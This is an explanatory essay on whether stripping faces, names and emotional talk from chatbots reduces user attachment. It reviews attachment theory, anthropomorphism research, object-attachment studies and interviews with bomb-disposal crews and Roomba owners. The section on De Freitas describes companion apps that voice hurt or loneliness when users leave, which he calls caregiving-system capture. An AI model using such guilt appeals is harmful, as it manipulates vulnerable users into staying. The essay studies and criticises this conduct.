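# Does removing humanlike cues from AI interfaces reduce user attachment?

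## What counts as attachment, dependence and a humanlike cue

Some people grow close to chatbots. They name the program, confide in it and describe it as a friend or partner. This happens with companion apps such as Replika, which are built for an ongoing personal relationship, and with general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, which some people also use for company. Designers and regulators often assume that the closeness comes from humanlike cues, meaning any feature that suggests a person, such as a face, a name, a voice, an informal tone or talk of feelings. If they are right, de-anthropomorphised design, which removes or weakens those cues, should leave people less attached and less dependent.

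The same language model can be offered through two interfaces. One gives it the name Maya, a smiling portrait and a soft voice, and opens the evening's chat with "I was hoping you'd come back." The other gives it a robot icon, no name and a neutral tone, and opens with an empty text box. Both versions are equally fluent, keep the same record of what the user typed last week and are available at three in the morning. Someone going through a divorce could talk to either one every night. Whether that person would become less attached to the version with the robot icon is an empirical question, but it is hard to test until "attached" and "humanlike" have fixed meanings, and researchers have used both words loosely.

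### Attachment and its neighbours

Attachment theory, which began as an account of infants and their caregivers, defines attachment more strictly than everyday speech, in which "attached" can just mean fond. Dolan (2026) explains in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* that a stable attachment bond serves four functions. The person wants to stay close to the attachment figure, turns to it as a safe haven in distress, uses it as a secure base for exploring the world, and feels distress at separation.

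A chatbot user might show the four markers by opening the app on waking with nothing to ask, turning to it before anyone else after a bad day, facing a hard talk with a boss more easily because the chatbot will be there afterwards, and feeling a sadness during an outage that losing a search engine would not cause. The third marker, the secure base, has the least evidence. In *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial proposing a research framework, Lakhan (2026) calls the evidence for it tentative. But Julian De Freitas, as summarised by the HBS AI Institute, argues that companion use meets all four markers.

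Attachment is different from liking a product or using it a lot. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that similar amounts of use can go with casual enjoyment, occasional reassurance or a central role in how someone manages their emotions. A usage log alone is therefore weak evidence of attachment. Companionship means friendly company, which a person can enjoy without missing it when it stops. A parasocial relationship is a one-sided emotional tie to a media figure such as a newsreader; a chatbot differs at least on the surface, because it replies. Anthropomorphism, the user's attribution of human traits to a thing, is also distinct from attachment, because a person can know that a companion is software and still grieve for it.

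Emotional dependence is relying on something for comfort or mood so heavily that it is hard to give up or crowds out other sources of support. It overlaps with attachment, but either can occur without the other. Lakhan describes two invented people who are both attached to a companion, though only the second looks dependent in a worrying way. The first feels close to the companion, prefers its familiar voice and grieves when the company changes it, yet sleeps, works and sees friends as before. The second keeps using it against their own goals, loses sleep for weeks and feels marked distress when trying to pause.

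Addiction also requires loss of control over the habit, neglect of other parts of life, or persistence despite real harm. *People are not becoming "AIholic"* identifies at least four published scales for ChatGPT addiction, all based on the criteria for substance use disorder, and cautions against calling intensive or habitual use an addiction without convincing evidence of negative consequences and impaired control. Self-described addiction is not always emotional. A University of British Columbia study of 334 Reddit posts, reported in UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), found three patterns of self-described addiction, one of which centred on seeking information. A colder tone would not obviously help that group.

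### What researchers have measured

A critical narrative review led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, applied these stricter definitions to research from 2010 to 2025. According to Dolan, it rests on 12 original studies, ten peer-reviewed and two still preprints, and uses seven other reviews and essays only for framing. The team sorted the studies by whether the machine had a body and what technology it used, reasoning that a robot in the room, a scripted chatbot and a generative model create different conditions for a bond.

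The reviewers conclude that the 12 studies do not demonstrate either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. People do form personally meaningful connections with these machines, but their involvement varies widely, and the reviewers found no single path from warm feelings to clinical disorder.

That is a judgement on the studies, and it leaves open what the participants felt. One of the 12 studies surveyed students who used Replika. Of these students, 90 percent reported loneliness and 90 percent felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot, but neither figure establishes whether they used the app as a secure base or would have suffered without it. The review is also limited because the record-level logs from its original database search did not survive. The reviewers therefore checked every included source against published records, dropped a doctoral dissertation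 and a healthcare survey, and added an overlooked study that combined app reviews with an open-ended survey of 66 users. The resulting set is not exhaustive, and nobody can now audit what the first screening excluded. The review gives good reason to distrust the word "attachment" in a paper's title, but much weaker reason to think that attachment to chatbots is rare.

The questionnaires have the same problem. Lakhan describes the AI Attachment Scale, which Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed across five studies with 1,259 participants. Its 15 items cover emotional closeness, social substitution (AI contact in place of human contact) and normative regard (respect or moral consideration for the AI). Emotional closeness resembles the safe haven, but the scale has no separate dimension for the secure base or separation distress. Neuroscience News' *How Humans Emotionally Bond With AI* describes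 a scale from Japan with two dimensions, attachment anxiety and avoidance. These capture how someone relates to an AI, and a person could score on either without a bond that serves the four functions.

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* argues that dependence measures built on addiction symptoms may confound emotional with functional dependence. Goh and colleagues' Generative AI Dependency Scale, as Lakhan describes it, covers preoccupation, negative consequences and withdrawal. A programmer whose coding assistant goes down for a day may well report something like withdrawal without feeling any affection for it. Definitions can cause similar confusion. One work covered in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* defines generative AI addiction as an excessive attachment to AI systems together with difficulty in stopping, so under that definition nobody can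 be addicted without being attached.

*What is Digital Attachment?* defines attachment differently, as a sustained, emotionally invested bond with a digital entity that is or seems responsive, and includes perceived agency among its four dimensions. That definition may suit other purposes, but it fits this question poorly because any redesign that makes a chatbot seem less like an agent would lower attachment by definition. The four classical markers avoid this problem because they describe what the person does and feels, without assuming anything about what the person is attached to.

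### Four layers of humanlike cues

Humanlike cues are features of a product that can lead users to anthropomorphise it, or attribute human qualities to it. Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026) make this distinction between cues and anthropomorphism in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based…*. The cues they list include first-person pronouns, phrases such as "I think" and "I feel", personas, emojis, names, voices and avatars. Definitions of anthropomorphism were mostly consistent across the 22 studies they reviewed, but the ways of putting it into practice varied considerably. Two experiments described as making a chatbot "less human" may therefore have removed quite different cues.

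The table below sorts humanlike cues into four layers by how closely each is tied to the product's purpose. Its last column is a design judgement and is not based on measurements.

| Layer | Examples | What removal costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appearance and voice | Face, avatar, body, spoken voice | Little in a text product; a great deal where speech is the interface |
| Wording | Human name, "I", "I feel", emoji | Some stiff sentences |
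| Social behaviour | Warmth, self-disclosure, expressed need | Little in an assistant; much of the point of a companion app |
| Features that come with usefulness | Fluency, memory, constant availability | The product does its job worse |

Disclaimers are a popular way to make an AI's wording less humanlike, but a first-person disclaimer adds one humanlike cue as it removes another. In *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026) coded 2,000 ChatGPT responses from a public collection of real chats, then gave several models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation 100 prompts designed to draw out humanlike behaviour. They found 17 such behaviours. Some are predictable, such as "Glad you enjoyed it!" or an apology for confusion. But they also classify "As an AI language model, I can understand that" as self-reference, and a sentence beginning "I don't have a personal name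 like a human" as awareness. The coders say they read the responses generously, and the models are several generations old.

Companion apps depend more on social cues than general-purpose assistants do. A company could remove expressed need ("I get lonely when you're gone") from a general-purpose assistant and few people would notice. If it removed expressed need, warmth and self-disclosure from a companion app, the app would become a general-purpose assistant.

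A developer can't remove the fourth layer entirely and still have a useful chatbot. They can switch off long-term memory or cap the length of sessions, though doing so has drawbacks. But the model still has to produce fluent, relevant replies, and these themselves suggest a mind. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the impression of a mind that coherent, responsive language creates, after the habit of seeing faces in clouds. They add that people may still have this impression when they know they are talking to a computer, and that fluent dialogue and memory-like personalisation can make computation look like understanding or care.

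Mind perception, or seeing something as having a mind, has two dimensions that matter here: agency, the capacity to plan and act, and experience, the capacity to feel. An avatar with a sad face or a line such as "I missed you" mostly suggests experience, while competent help with a tax form mostly suggests agency. Removing the cues in the top three rows of the table would probably make the system seem less able to feel but just as able to plan and act. Whether attachment depends on perceived experience is an empirical question.

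### Three possible results of removal

If a company replaces Maya with the robot icon, attachment might fall, stay the same, or relocate, meaning that attachment or dependence reappears in another feature, product or form of use.

To show that removing humanlike cues reduces attachment, researchers would have to assign people at random to the two versions, because those who want a warm companion would otherwise choose the warm one. They would have to measure the four markers separately from dependence. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* describes dependence in terms of impaired control, distress and reliance that displaces valued offline activity. Researchers would also have to track everyone who quit, because if the stripped version drives away the people most inclined to bond, average attachment among those who stay will drop even though nobody's feelings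 have changed. Because a bond takes weeks to form, a month-long trial would be better than a ten-minute chat. Ending the trial would also test the fourth marker, since *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* warns that participants who lose access to a chatbot when a study closes may be at risk of grief.

It is hard to establish that a humanlike cue has no effect on attachment. *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, a field study with older adults, found that a robot's emotive behaviour had no significant influence on their overall attachment, which ranged from low to medium. Yet two participants became highly attached and stayed so throughout, and both had seen the emotive version. With so few participants, the result is compatible with either no effect or a strong effect on a susceptible minority. To show convincingly that a cue has no effect, a study needs a sample large enough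 to rule out any meaningful difference, and it needs to examine the most attached users as well as the average.

Relocation is the awkward case, because in ordinary data each form of it passes for one of the other two results.

When a humanlike cue is removed, the user's attachment may shift to another feature of the same product. For example, a user who no longer sees the chatbot's face might come to value that it still mentions her dog by name. Her total attachment score could stay the same, so a study that measured only the total would find no change. To detect the shift, researchers would have to remove features one at a time or ask people what they would miss most.

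Removing humanlike cues may shift a user's attachment to another product instead of reducing it. For example, a user might leave a product that now has a robot icon and download a companion app with a portrait and a voice. Attachment would then fall in the first company's figures, and a regulator who relied on them would conclude that the redesign had worked. Detecting the shift would require a study that follows people across all the products they use.

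A user's affection for a chatbot may give way to habitual or practical reliance. She no longer feels much for it, but she cannot write to her ex-husband without running the message past it. Her score on an attachment scale would fall, which would look like a success, but she would spend as many hours using the chatbot and find it just as hard to stop.

Lakhan's editorial helps clarify this last form. It mainly distinguishes reliance on what an AI can do from reliance on the continuity of one particular perceived relationship. Someone who needs the capability should accept an equally capable replacement, whereas someone who needs the relationship may go on feeling the loss. Lakhan proposes testing this by comparing a familiar persona with an unfamiliar assistant, matched as closely as possible on ability, memory, speed and quality of help, while separately varying whether users believe they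 are talking to the same partner as before. The editorial reports no data from such an experiment. It also cautions that merely preferring the familiar persona would not be a sign of anything wrong, since people tend to prefer familiar things.

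## Why people might bond with machines that have no humanlike features

Removing Maya's face and name should weaken a user's attachment if the user was responding to an apparent person. But if the user was attached because Maya always answers, even at three in the morning, the bond should be nearly as strong with the robot icon. Psychologists' explanations of why people warm to machines differ on this point. Most of them predate fluent chatbots, so applying them to companion apps takes some extrapolation.

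### Users who supply the humanity themselves

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo argued in *On Seeing Human* (2007) that three factors help explain why people anthropomorphise some things and not others. The first is available knowledge. People don't know what it is like to be a machine, so they draw on their experience of being human, especially when the machine has eyes or a voice. The second is effectance motivation, the wish to predict and control one's surroundings, which Waytz discusses in *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*. A driver who decides that a car is stubborn, for example, has an explanation for its behaviour. The third is the need for company, which people who lack human connection may try to meet with nonhuman things.

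The theory predicts that removing a machine's eyes and voice will reduce anthropomorphism somewhat, because users have less reason to think of a person. But lonely users still want company, and can attribute human qualities to the machine without those cues. As Epley said in a press release carried by Science 2.0's *Anthropomorphism people can cure loneliness by turning things into people*, "you can make up people when you're motivated to do so." By this reasoning, removing humanlike cues should work least well for lonely users.

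The best-known evidence comes from Epley, Akalis and colleagues (2008), in *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction*. In their first study, lonelier people attributed more humanlike traits to gadgets, such as an alarm clock that moves away from the sleeper. In the other two studies, the researchers induced loneliness, in one case by telling people that they were the type to end up alone. Those studies measured belief in supernatural beings and how people saw their pets, so the paper's evidence about machines is correlational.

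Studies have not consistently found that lonelier people anthropomorphize more. Bartz, Tchalova and Fenerci (2016), in *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism*, found the correlation again in 178 people. They also asked participants to think about either someone they trusted or an acquaintance, list six of that person's traits and imagine being together. Those who thought about someone they trusted anthropomorphized less. But when Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024), in *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, repeated the correlational part with 885 Americans, they found little or no link. Chambers (2024), in *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism*, calls this a non-replication and adds that later attempts to induce loneliness had also given mixed results.

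The null result also has problems. In their *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter #750*, the replication team concede that answers bunched at the bottom of the scale and that correlations within the measures were low, which makes any real link harder to detect. Other work suggests the opposite effect. PsyPost's *Social connectedness amplifies the tendency to attribute human traits to robots* (2023) covers three studies by Jianning Dang and Li Liu. In the first, people humanised robots more than a control group did if the researchers had led them to feel socially connected, while those led to feel disconnected did not differ from the controls. PsyPost notes, though, that participants in these studies never met a robot, but imagined one from pictures, descriptions or a very short video.

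Wanting company may matter more than being lonely. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found that a wish for company predicted how much people humanised a companion chatbot, but loneliness at the start of the trial did not. Users who want company should therefore be the most likely to keep seeing a chatbot as a person after its humanlike cues are removed, whether or not they are lonely.

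The replication supported the effectance factor more strongly than the loneliness factor. Xiao and colleagues found that people humanised a gadget less when they saw it as more controllable. A stable persona makes a chatbot easier to predict, so removing it could raise anthropomorphism again if the chatbot's behaviour became more erratic. None of these studies tested that possibility.

According to ISPR's *Study* (2014), researchers showed people a series of morphed faces and asked which were alive. Lonelier people said "alive" more often, both when a questionnaire had measured their need for connection and when the researchers had induced it with a bleak forecast about their social future. If lonely users have a lower threshold for seeing life, making an avatar more cartoonish would reduce attachment in other users first. Removing the face altogether might still reduce it in everyone.

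The three-factor theory explains anthropomorphism, but people do not always become attached to the things they anthropomorphize. For example, a person can call a car stubborn and still sell it without regret.

### Social habits without belief in a mind

People may also treat a machine socially without thinking it has a mind. In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues proposed that computers are social actors, meaning that people apply social rules to them out of habit. In one of their best-known experiments, people who had worked with a computer rated its performance more kindly when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, much as they might soften criticism to someone's face. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025), in *INTIMA*, a benchmark for companionship behaviour in language models, say that people apply these social rules unconsciously.

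Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA had prompted similar behaviour in the 1960s. The program used only text, matching patterns in what a user typed and, in its most famous script, turning them into a psychotherapist's questions. Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private, even though she had watched him work on the program for months. ELIZA is an imperfect example of a machine without humanlike cues, though, because it had a woman's name and a therapist's manner, and it replied in English.

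If typed text is enough to trigger the habit of responding socially, then removing Maya's portrait should do little to reduce attachment. The robot-icon version still takes turns, answers in sentences and fills a role that a person could fill. A notice that the system is not human should also have little effect, because the habit doesn't depend on believing that the system is human. A large drop in attachment would require removing enough cues that people no longer respond socially, which for a chatbot probably means giving up conversation.

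Being polite to a computer for a few minutes is weak evidence that someone would become attached to it and miss it. Kaffee and colleagues found people describing ChatGPT in social terms, and they treat this as confirming the theory. But their analysis rests on 53 Reddit posts, which they picked from 698 because they gave detailed personal accounts of companionship. Posts chosen this way were bound to contain a lot of social language, and they can't show how common the response is or whether minimal cues produced it.

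### Leaning on things when people seem unreliable

Research on belongings offers the clearest case of something like attachment to a thing with no face, voice or words. In *Attachment to objects as compensation for close others' perceived unreliability*, Keefer, Landau and colleagues (2012) proposed that people rely on objects when the people close to them seem unreliable. They drew on the psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott, who thought that a blanket or teddy bear comforts a child partly because the child has complete control over it.

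Keefer (2011), in *Attachment to Objects as a Compensatory Strategy*, reports an early version of the first two studies. In one, 99 people recruited online wrote about times when either a close person or a stranger had come through for them or let them down. Those who wrote about a close person letting them down then averaged 3.16 on a scale of attachment to their belongings, compared with 2.66 for those who wrote about a close person helping and 2.41 for those who wrote about strangers letting them down. In the other study, with 48 people, those who wrote about people close to them letting them down scored 3.17, compared with 2.51 for those who wrote about letting themselves down.

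Keefer attributed the effect to attachment anxiety (worry that others will not be there) rather than attachment avoidance (reluctance to depend on them). The statistical evidence for this distinction is weak, because the confidence interval for the indirect effect through anxiety (0.02 to 0.50) barely excludes zero and the one for avoidance (−0.02 to 0.45) barely includes it. Park (2019), in *The Role of Mobile Attachment*, found the same pattern in a survey of 231 people about their phones, which gives the distinction some support.

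The third study in the 2012 paper is the most relevant to chatbots because it measured separation distress. The researchers prompted some participants to doubt their relationships, then took participants' mobile phones away. Those prompted to feel doubt became more anxious about the separation and more eager to get their phones back. This held regardless of how useful they thought the phone was for reaching other people, which weakens the objection that they were really missing their friends.

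In a later dissertation, *The Use of Material Objects as a Secure Base*, Keefer (2014) tested whether an object can give someone the confidence to explore. In the first of five studies, 103 students memorised sentences about either shaky or supportive relationships. Each then placed a picture frame on the desk. It held their own initials, the name of someone close or the name of a belonging they wished they owned. Among students who displayed their initials, interest in new experiences was lower after the shaky sentences (4.89 on a seven-point scale) than after the supportive ones (5.50). With an object's name in the frame, interest after the shaky sentences was 5.41, about the same as with a loved one's name (5.49). After the supportive sentences, though, the object's name lowered interest to 4.94.

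In the last study, Keefer tested what kind of object works by giving 106 students the same headphones with one of two invented reviews, which praised them as either durable or likely to impress other people. Students high in attachment anxiety reported more interest in exploring when they had read that the headphones were durable, so dependability seems to have been the quality that mattered to them.

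These studies measured intentions minutes after a prompt. None of the five used an object the participant already owned, so they can't show an existing bond with a particular thing. Keefer acknowledges a related weakness in the 2011 work. Mary Ainsworth, a founder of attachment theory, required an attachment bond to have a specific target and to last, but the scale asked about "belongings" in general. By that strict definition, the studies show people seeking security from things and disliking separation from them, which is somewhat less than attachment.

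In the procedures Keefer describes, participants weren't told to see an object as humanlike, and the effect appeared anyway. But he didn't measure whether they saw it that way, so he left it to future research to determine whether the effect depended on anthropomorphism. He thought a more humanlike object might attract someone who wants a person, and might equally put off someone whom people have made anxious. By 2014 he was asking the same thing about Siri, Apple's voice assistant. A device that talks and acts on its own lacks the passivity that made the blanket reassuring, but it comes closer to offering what a person offers.

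If the object account carries over to chatbots, removing humanlike cues should leave most of the attachment intact as long as the system stays dependable. Some anxious users might even prefer the robot icon. Outages and lost memory would damage the bond far more than changing the portrait. Whether such a bond does harm is a separate question. *Attachment Anxiety Mitigates the Well-Being Costs of Object Attachment* (Keefer and Rothschild, 2021) reports a survey of 394 people and a diary study of 413. Attachment to objects was generally associated with poorer well-being, but among people who felt insecure about others, that link disappeared and sometimes reversed.

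### Companions that give comfort and ask for it

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) accepts that people attach to objects but argues that AI companions are much stronger targets for attachment. It compares five kinds of target on seven features that De Freitas expects to intensify a bond. Objects have only constant availability, and celebrities have only an apparent inner life. Pets respond to their owners, are there when wanted, seem sentient, do not judge and elicit care, but they offer little empathy or validation. Humans offer both but fall short on availability and withholding judgement. AI companions have all seven features, at least in part.

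Without a face, a name or talk of feelings, a chatbot would seem less sentient and less empathetic, and would elicit less care. It would still respond, be available at any hour and refrain from judging, and it could still validate what the user typed. It would therefore keep four of the seven features, while an ordinary object has one. De Freitas presents the categories as ideal types and does not weight the features, so his comparison suggests that some attachment would survive but does not indicate how much.

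His evidence that companion users show all four markers of attachment is uneven. As evidence that users seek closeness, he cites interviews with 14 Replika users who talked to the app daily and a survey in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. But daily use can be habit, and feeling close is not quite the same as seeking closeness. His evidence for separation distress is better, since Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about. As evidence that companions serve as a safe haven, he cites experiments in which they temporarily relieved loneliness and a survey of 1,060 teenagers, 12 percent of whom used companions for emotional or mental health support.

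On a strict reading, the claim fails on the secure base marker. De Freitas cites students who felt more connected to their university after six weeks with a wellness companion, and teenagers who practised social interactions with one. But people can also practise a conversation in front of a mirror, and neither result establishes that the bond gave anyone the confidence to explore, which Keefer's experiments were at least designed to measure. De Freitas calls the evidence for this marker the most tentative of the four. The evidence for the different markers also comes largely from different groups of people. It is reasonable to conclude that some committed Replika users show three of the markers, but his review does not identify anyone who shows all four.

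De Freitas's argument about caregiving is more original. Psychologists distinguish the attachment system, which leads people to seek comfort when distressed, from the caregiving system, which leads them to protect and comfort others who seem needy or distressed. A blanket engages only the attachment system, but a companion app that responds to a goodbye by expressing hurt engages both, so the user who leaves gives up a source of comfort and also abandons something that appears to need them. De Freitas calls this caregiving-system capture. He suspects that adolescents are especially susceptible, as are older people who have lost family or pets and so have fewer others to look after.

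He makes two predictions that he considers testable. The first is that making users more attached, for example through personalisation, should make simulated distress affect them more strongly. The second is that feelings of guilt or responsibility towards the AI should help explain why some people replace human contact with it, even after allowing for the comfort they get. If the second is right, part of the problem would be that people direct their care towards the chatbot, and not only that it soothes them.

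On this account, expressed need matters more than a realistic appearance. The Tamagotchi, a virtual pet from the 1990s, suggests that a few pixels that need feeding can be enough to create attachment. A company that removed Maya's portrait but kept "I get lonely when you're gone" would be keeping the cue that matters more. De Freitas recommends close to the opposite, which is to keep availability, validation and empathic replies but remove guilt appeals and simulated distress when the user leaves.

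### The case that perceived mind drives the bond

These explanations may understate how much people care whether the machine understands or feels anything. Someone who types out the story of a divorce usually wants to be understood, and it is hard to feel understood by something that seems to understand nothing. De Freitas himself cites experiments in which companions relieved loneliness mainly because users felt heard, while conversational performance mattered less. People also don't feel guilty about abandoning something they think can't suffer. If users bond with a machine because they believe it can feel, removing the cues that suggest feeling should eliminate both the comfort and the guilt.

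Experiments with consumer products support the argument. The World Economic Forum's *In a connected world, people are feeling lonelier* (2017) describes research in which humanlike products met some of people's need for social reassurance, much as contact with a person often does. Reminding people that the products were not alive removed the effect. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people bond out of a habit that needs no belief in a mind, or that lonely people can always fill in what is missing. However, this was a short-term effect on a need, and a reminder may do less to weaken a bond formed over months.

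Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* reports Epley's view that eyes or a voice can trigger people's idea of what is human, and that subtle touches are enough. If so, cues can strongly affect how people see a machine, and designers who leave one or two in place could undo the work of removing the rest. Scott Akalis, a co-author of the 2008 loneliness experiments, told The Harvard Crimson's *Hey, Professor!* that the best company for a lonely student would be the object most like a person. No experiment backed this advice to a student magazine, but it shows that someone can believe that lonely people imagine human qualities in objects and still think cues matter.

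In De Freitas's paper, Replika users placed their companion above their friends, whereas ChatGPT users placed ChatGPT below every human relationship they rated. This also fits the perceived-mind view, since Replika has far more humanlike cues. But people who want a relationship are more likely to choose Replika in the first place, so the gap could exist even if the cues had no effect.

### What each account predicts

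Measuring attachment alone would not distinguish between these accounts. Suppose Maya is redesigned as a robot icon and her users stay just as attached. If they still believe the system has feelings, either they imagined its human qualities themselves or the remaining cues were enough. If they now see it as a tool but are still attached to it, the object account seems right. Researchers therefore need to check whether the redesign changed how much of a mind users perceive in the system before interpreting its effect on attachment.

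| Account | If a redesign removes humanlike cues | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three-factor theory | Anthropomorphism falls, but least among people who want company | An equal or larger fall among those people |
| Computers as social actors | Social responses barely change while the system still converses | A large drop after removing only a face or name |
| Object attachment | Attachment holds if the system stays dependable | Attachment falls although dependability is unchanged |
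| De Freitas on attachment | Attachment falls in part, and the rest relocates to availability and validation | Attachment disappears although both remain |
| De Freitas on caregiving | Leaving gets easier only if expressed need goes | Leaving stays just as hard without expressed need |
| Perceived mind | Attachment falls sharply, in step with perceived experience | Perceived experience falls and attachment does not |

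## Interviews with people who use bomb-disposal robots and robot vacuums

If people can become attached to dependable things, or feel protective towards things that need help, they should sometimes bond with machines that have no face and cannot talk. Researchers have interviewed users of two such machines, bomb-disposal robots and robot vacuums. The bomb-disposal robots that US forces used in Iraq and Afghanistan were mostly low, remotely driven vehicles on tracks or wheels, with an arm and cameras. The Roomba, a robot vacuum that the American company iRobot has sold since 2002, is a disc that crosses the floor by itself and beeps. Press stories about soldiers giving their robots funerals and medals are better known than the interviews, but they are much weaker evidence.

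### What bomb-disposal crews told Julie Carpenter

Carpenter interviewed 23 US bomb-disposal personnel for her 2013 dissertation, *The Quiet Professional*. The 22 men and one woman had served for an average of 13 years. She advertised online and with flyers, but referrals from participants worked best. The interviews lasted about 40 minutes and combined 12 prepared questions with follow-ups. She and a colleague coded the transcripts separately, and two serving bomb-disposal specialists then checked the findings.

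All 23 interviewees defined a robot using words such as "tool", "device" or "machine". Many also talked about their own robots in ways they did not talk about other equipment. Some described the robot as part of themselves. A young Army sergeant, for example, called it an extension of his hands. A Marine said, half joking, that you could tell an operator's attitude from the way the robot worked. Others described the robot as a mascot, a pet or a teammate.

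Naming was common, but Carpenter gives no count. One soldier's team named every robot, often after film stars or musicians, and voted on the names. A Navy senior chief, whom she calls Jed, had served with one team that named its robots and another that didn't. He thought the first team did so because its members were younger and liked pranks. Carpenter told Holland Michel, in *The Professor of Robot Love*, that she had changed the robots' names because bomb-disposal specialists often know each other, and a robot's name could have identified its operator.

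When a bomb destroyed one of Jed's robots, he was first angry that the team had lost equipment and that he was a step closer to having to leave the truck himself. He also felt "a little melancholy", and was glad it was the robot and not a person. An Air Force sergeant described a sense of loss, but said it was nowhere near what he would feel if a friend were hurt. After one of the sergeant's colleagues lost a robot, a sign appeared at the base with the man's name and the question "Why did you kill me?" Another soldier said that if operators felt anything for their robots, it was mostly anger and frustration when the machines lost radio contact or started spinning in circles.

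Carpenter's participants reported that danger to the robot did not affect their decisions. One called robots "expendable" and said this was the reason for using them. Brady, a sergeant who used to coax his robot with endearments while he worked the controls, gave the most hedged answer. Asked whether he had ever hesitated to risk it, he said "yes and no". He would always send the robot before a person, but after four months with one machine he did not want to learn the quirks of another, a practical concern that would apply equally to a well-adjusted rifle.

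These are self-reports, and Carpenter could not watch the crews at work. An operator who had held back a robot out of affection would have been putting a colleague at risk, and might not admit it to a researcher. In the university's press release, Armstrong's *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*, Carpenter worried that feeling attached to something will affect decisions about it. That was not what her interviewees had reported about their own robots, but she was thinking partly of future robots that look more like people or animals.

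### Where the funerals and gun salutes came from

Carpenter's account of what operators said about their robots includes no funerals or gun salutes, although the press described her dissertation as a study of robot funerals. Such stories had already been circulating for years.

*Soldiers bond with battlefield robots* (Rothstein, 2006), a Reuters report, relays a story that Colin Angle, chief executive of the manufacturer iRobot, told at a technology conference. Angle said a robot called Scooby Doo had completed 35 missions before a bomb destroyed it, and a soldier begged the repair technicians to fix it because it had saved his life. According to Utrecht University, Joel Garreau of The Washington Post wrote the following year about soldiers who gave robots names, medals and "battlefield promotions". Strange Horizons credits the same newspaper with reporting on "Sgt. TALON", a robot with three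 Purple Hearts, the medal for troops wounded or killed in action. These awards were not official. Armed Forces Journal's *Robots on the battlefield* (2007) called the promotions honorary and put the Purple Hearts in quotation marks.

By 2009, P. W. Singer, who wrote a book on military robotics, had told LiveScience that several units had given their robots promotions, Purple Hearts and even a military funeral, according to the Oklahoma Gazette. A blog post, *band of brothers* (2009), quotes him at more length. He also described a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a disabled robot. If that happened, and affection was the reason, it would be a striking exception to what Carpenter's participants said about their decisions. But Singer was retelling the story, and neither account names the soldier.

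The link between Carpenter and the robot funerals is a single spoken remark. She told Armstrong that operators would say they were angry about losing a robot, but then add "poor little guy" or say that "they had a funeral for it". One or more operators may have mentioned a funeral to her, but she doesn't say when or where it was held, or how seriously. PBS NewsHour's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield* (2013) reported on the press release, and Schroeder, writing for the Daily Dot, reports that this set off discussions on Reddit.

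The story of the gun salute comes from one of those discussions. University of Washington Magazine identifies the poster as "mastersterling", who was consoling someone else over a lost robot. He wrote that some soldiers he had worked with lost a MARCbot, a small remote-controlled robot with a camera. He said they gave it a Purple Heart, a Bronze Star and a burial with a 21-gun salute at Taji, but he did not say that he was there.

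The story changed as people retold it. Slate's *Are Soldiers Too Emotionally Attached to Military Robots?* (2013) correctly distinguished "Boomer", the robot one poster was mourning, from the robot that received the gun salute. The Christian Science Monitor's *For a fallen robot, a 21-gun salute* put the salutes and Carpenter's research in the same article. Holland Michel's introduction to his interview with her went further and credited her study with finding that soldiers fall in love with robots and hold funerals for them. The university's magazine placed Taji in Tajikistan, although Camp Taji is north of Baghdad. *Requiem for a War Robot* (González, 2022) turned the comment into a full scene with a bugler, an open grave and 114-degree heat. It also gives the salute to Boomer and dates the medals to 2013, the year the comment appeared.

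The burial may well have taken place, but the public evidence for the salute is one anonymous, second-hand comment. That isn't enough to establish whether the soldiers were grieving, joking or both, let alone that such ceremonies were common.

González's own interviews are more useful, partly because they include Marines' dislike of robots as well as their attachment to them. One Marine told him about a robot that had survived so many bombs that its team decorated it with marker pens. When a bomb finally destroyed it, each member reportedly took home a piece. Another Marine's team had a robot that accelerated for no reason and drove itself into ditches beside suspected bombs. They eventually got rid of it by driving it over a pressure plate.

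### Devoted and ordinary Roomba owners

Researchers at Georgia Tech studied two samples of Roomba owners and got very different results. For *My Roomba Is Rambo*, Sung, Guo and colleagues (2007) started with 760 messages from an online forum for Roomba owners, 188 of which expressed some closeness to the machine. They then questioned 30 people who had already described strong ties to their Roombas in their posts, 18 by telephone and 12 by email.

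Twenty-one of the 30 owners had named their Roomba, and three listed it, with its name and age, when asked who lived in the household. Eighteen thought it had intentions, feelings or a character of its own. Owners "worried" about it and "felt sorry for" it when it got stuck. Some were surprised by their grief when they sent it for repair, and described it as dead, sick or hospitalised. One family found it hard to exchange their Roomba, "Spot", for another that would do the same job.

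The next year, *Housewives or Technophiles?*, by Sung, Grinter and colleagues, reported a survey of 379 owners. The researchers recruited over 90 percent of them through San Francisco classified ads on Craigslist and offered a $5 gift card. The sample was not random either and leaned towards young, well-educated internet users, but the researchers did not select people for loving their vacuum cleaner.

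| What owners did | 30 enthusiasts | 379 surveyed owners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named it | 21 (70%) | 87 (23%) |
| Gave it a gender | 16 (53%) | 135 (36%) |
| Saw a personality in it | 18 (60%) | 44 (12%) |
| Talked to it | Not counted | 42 (11%) |

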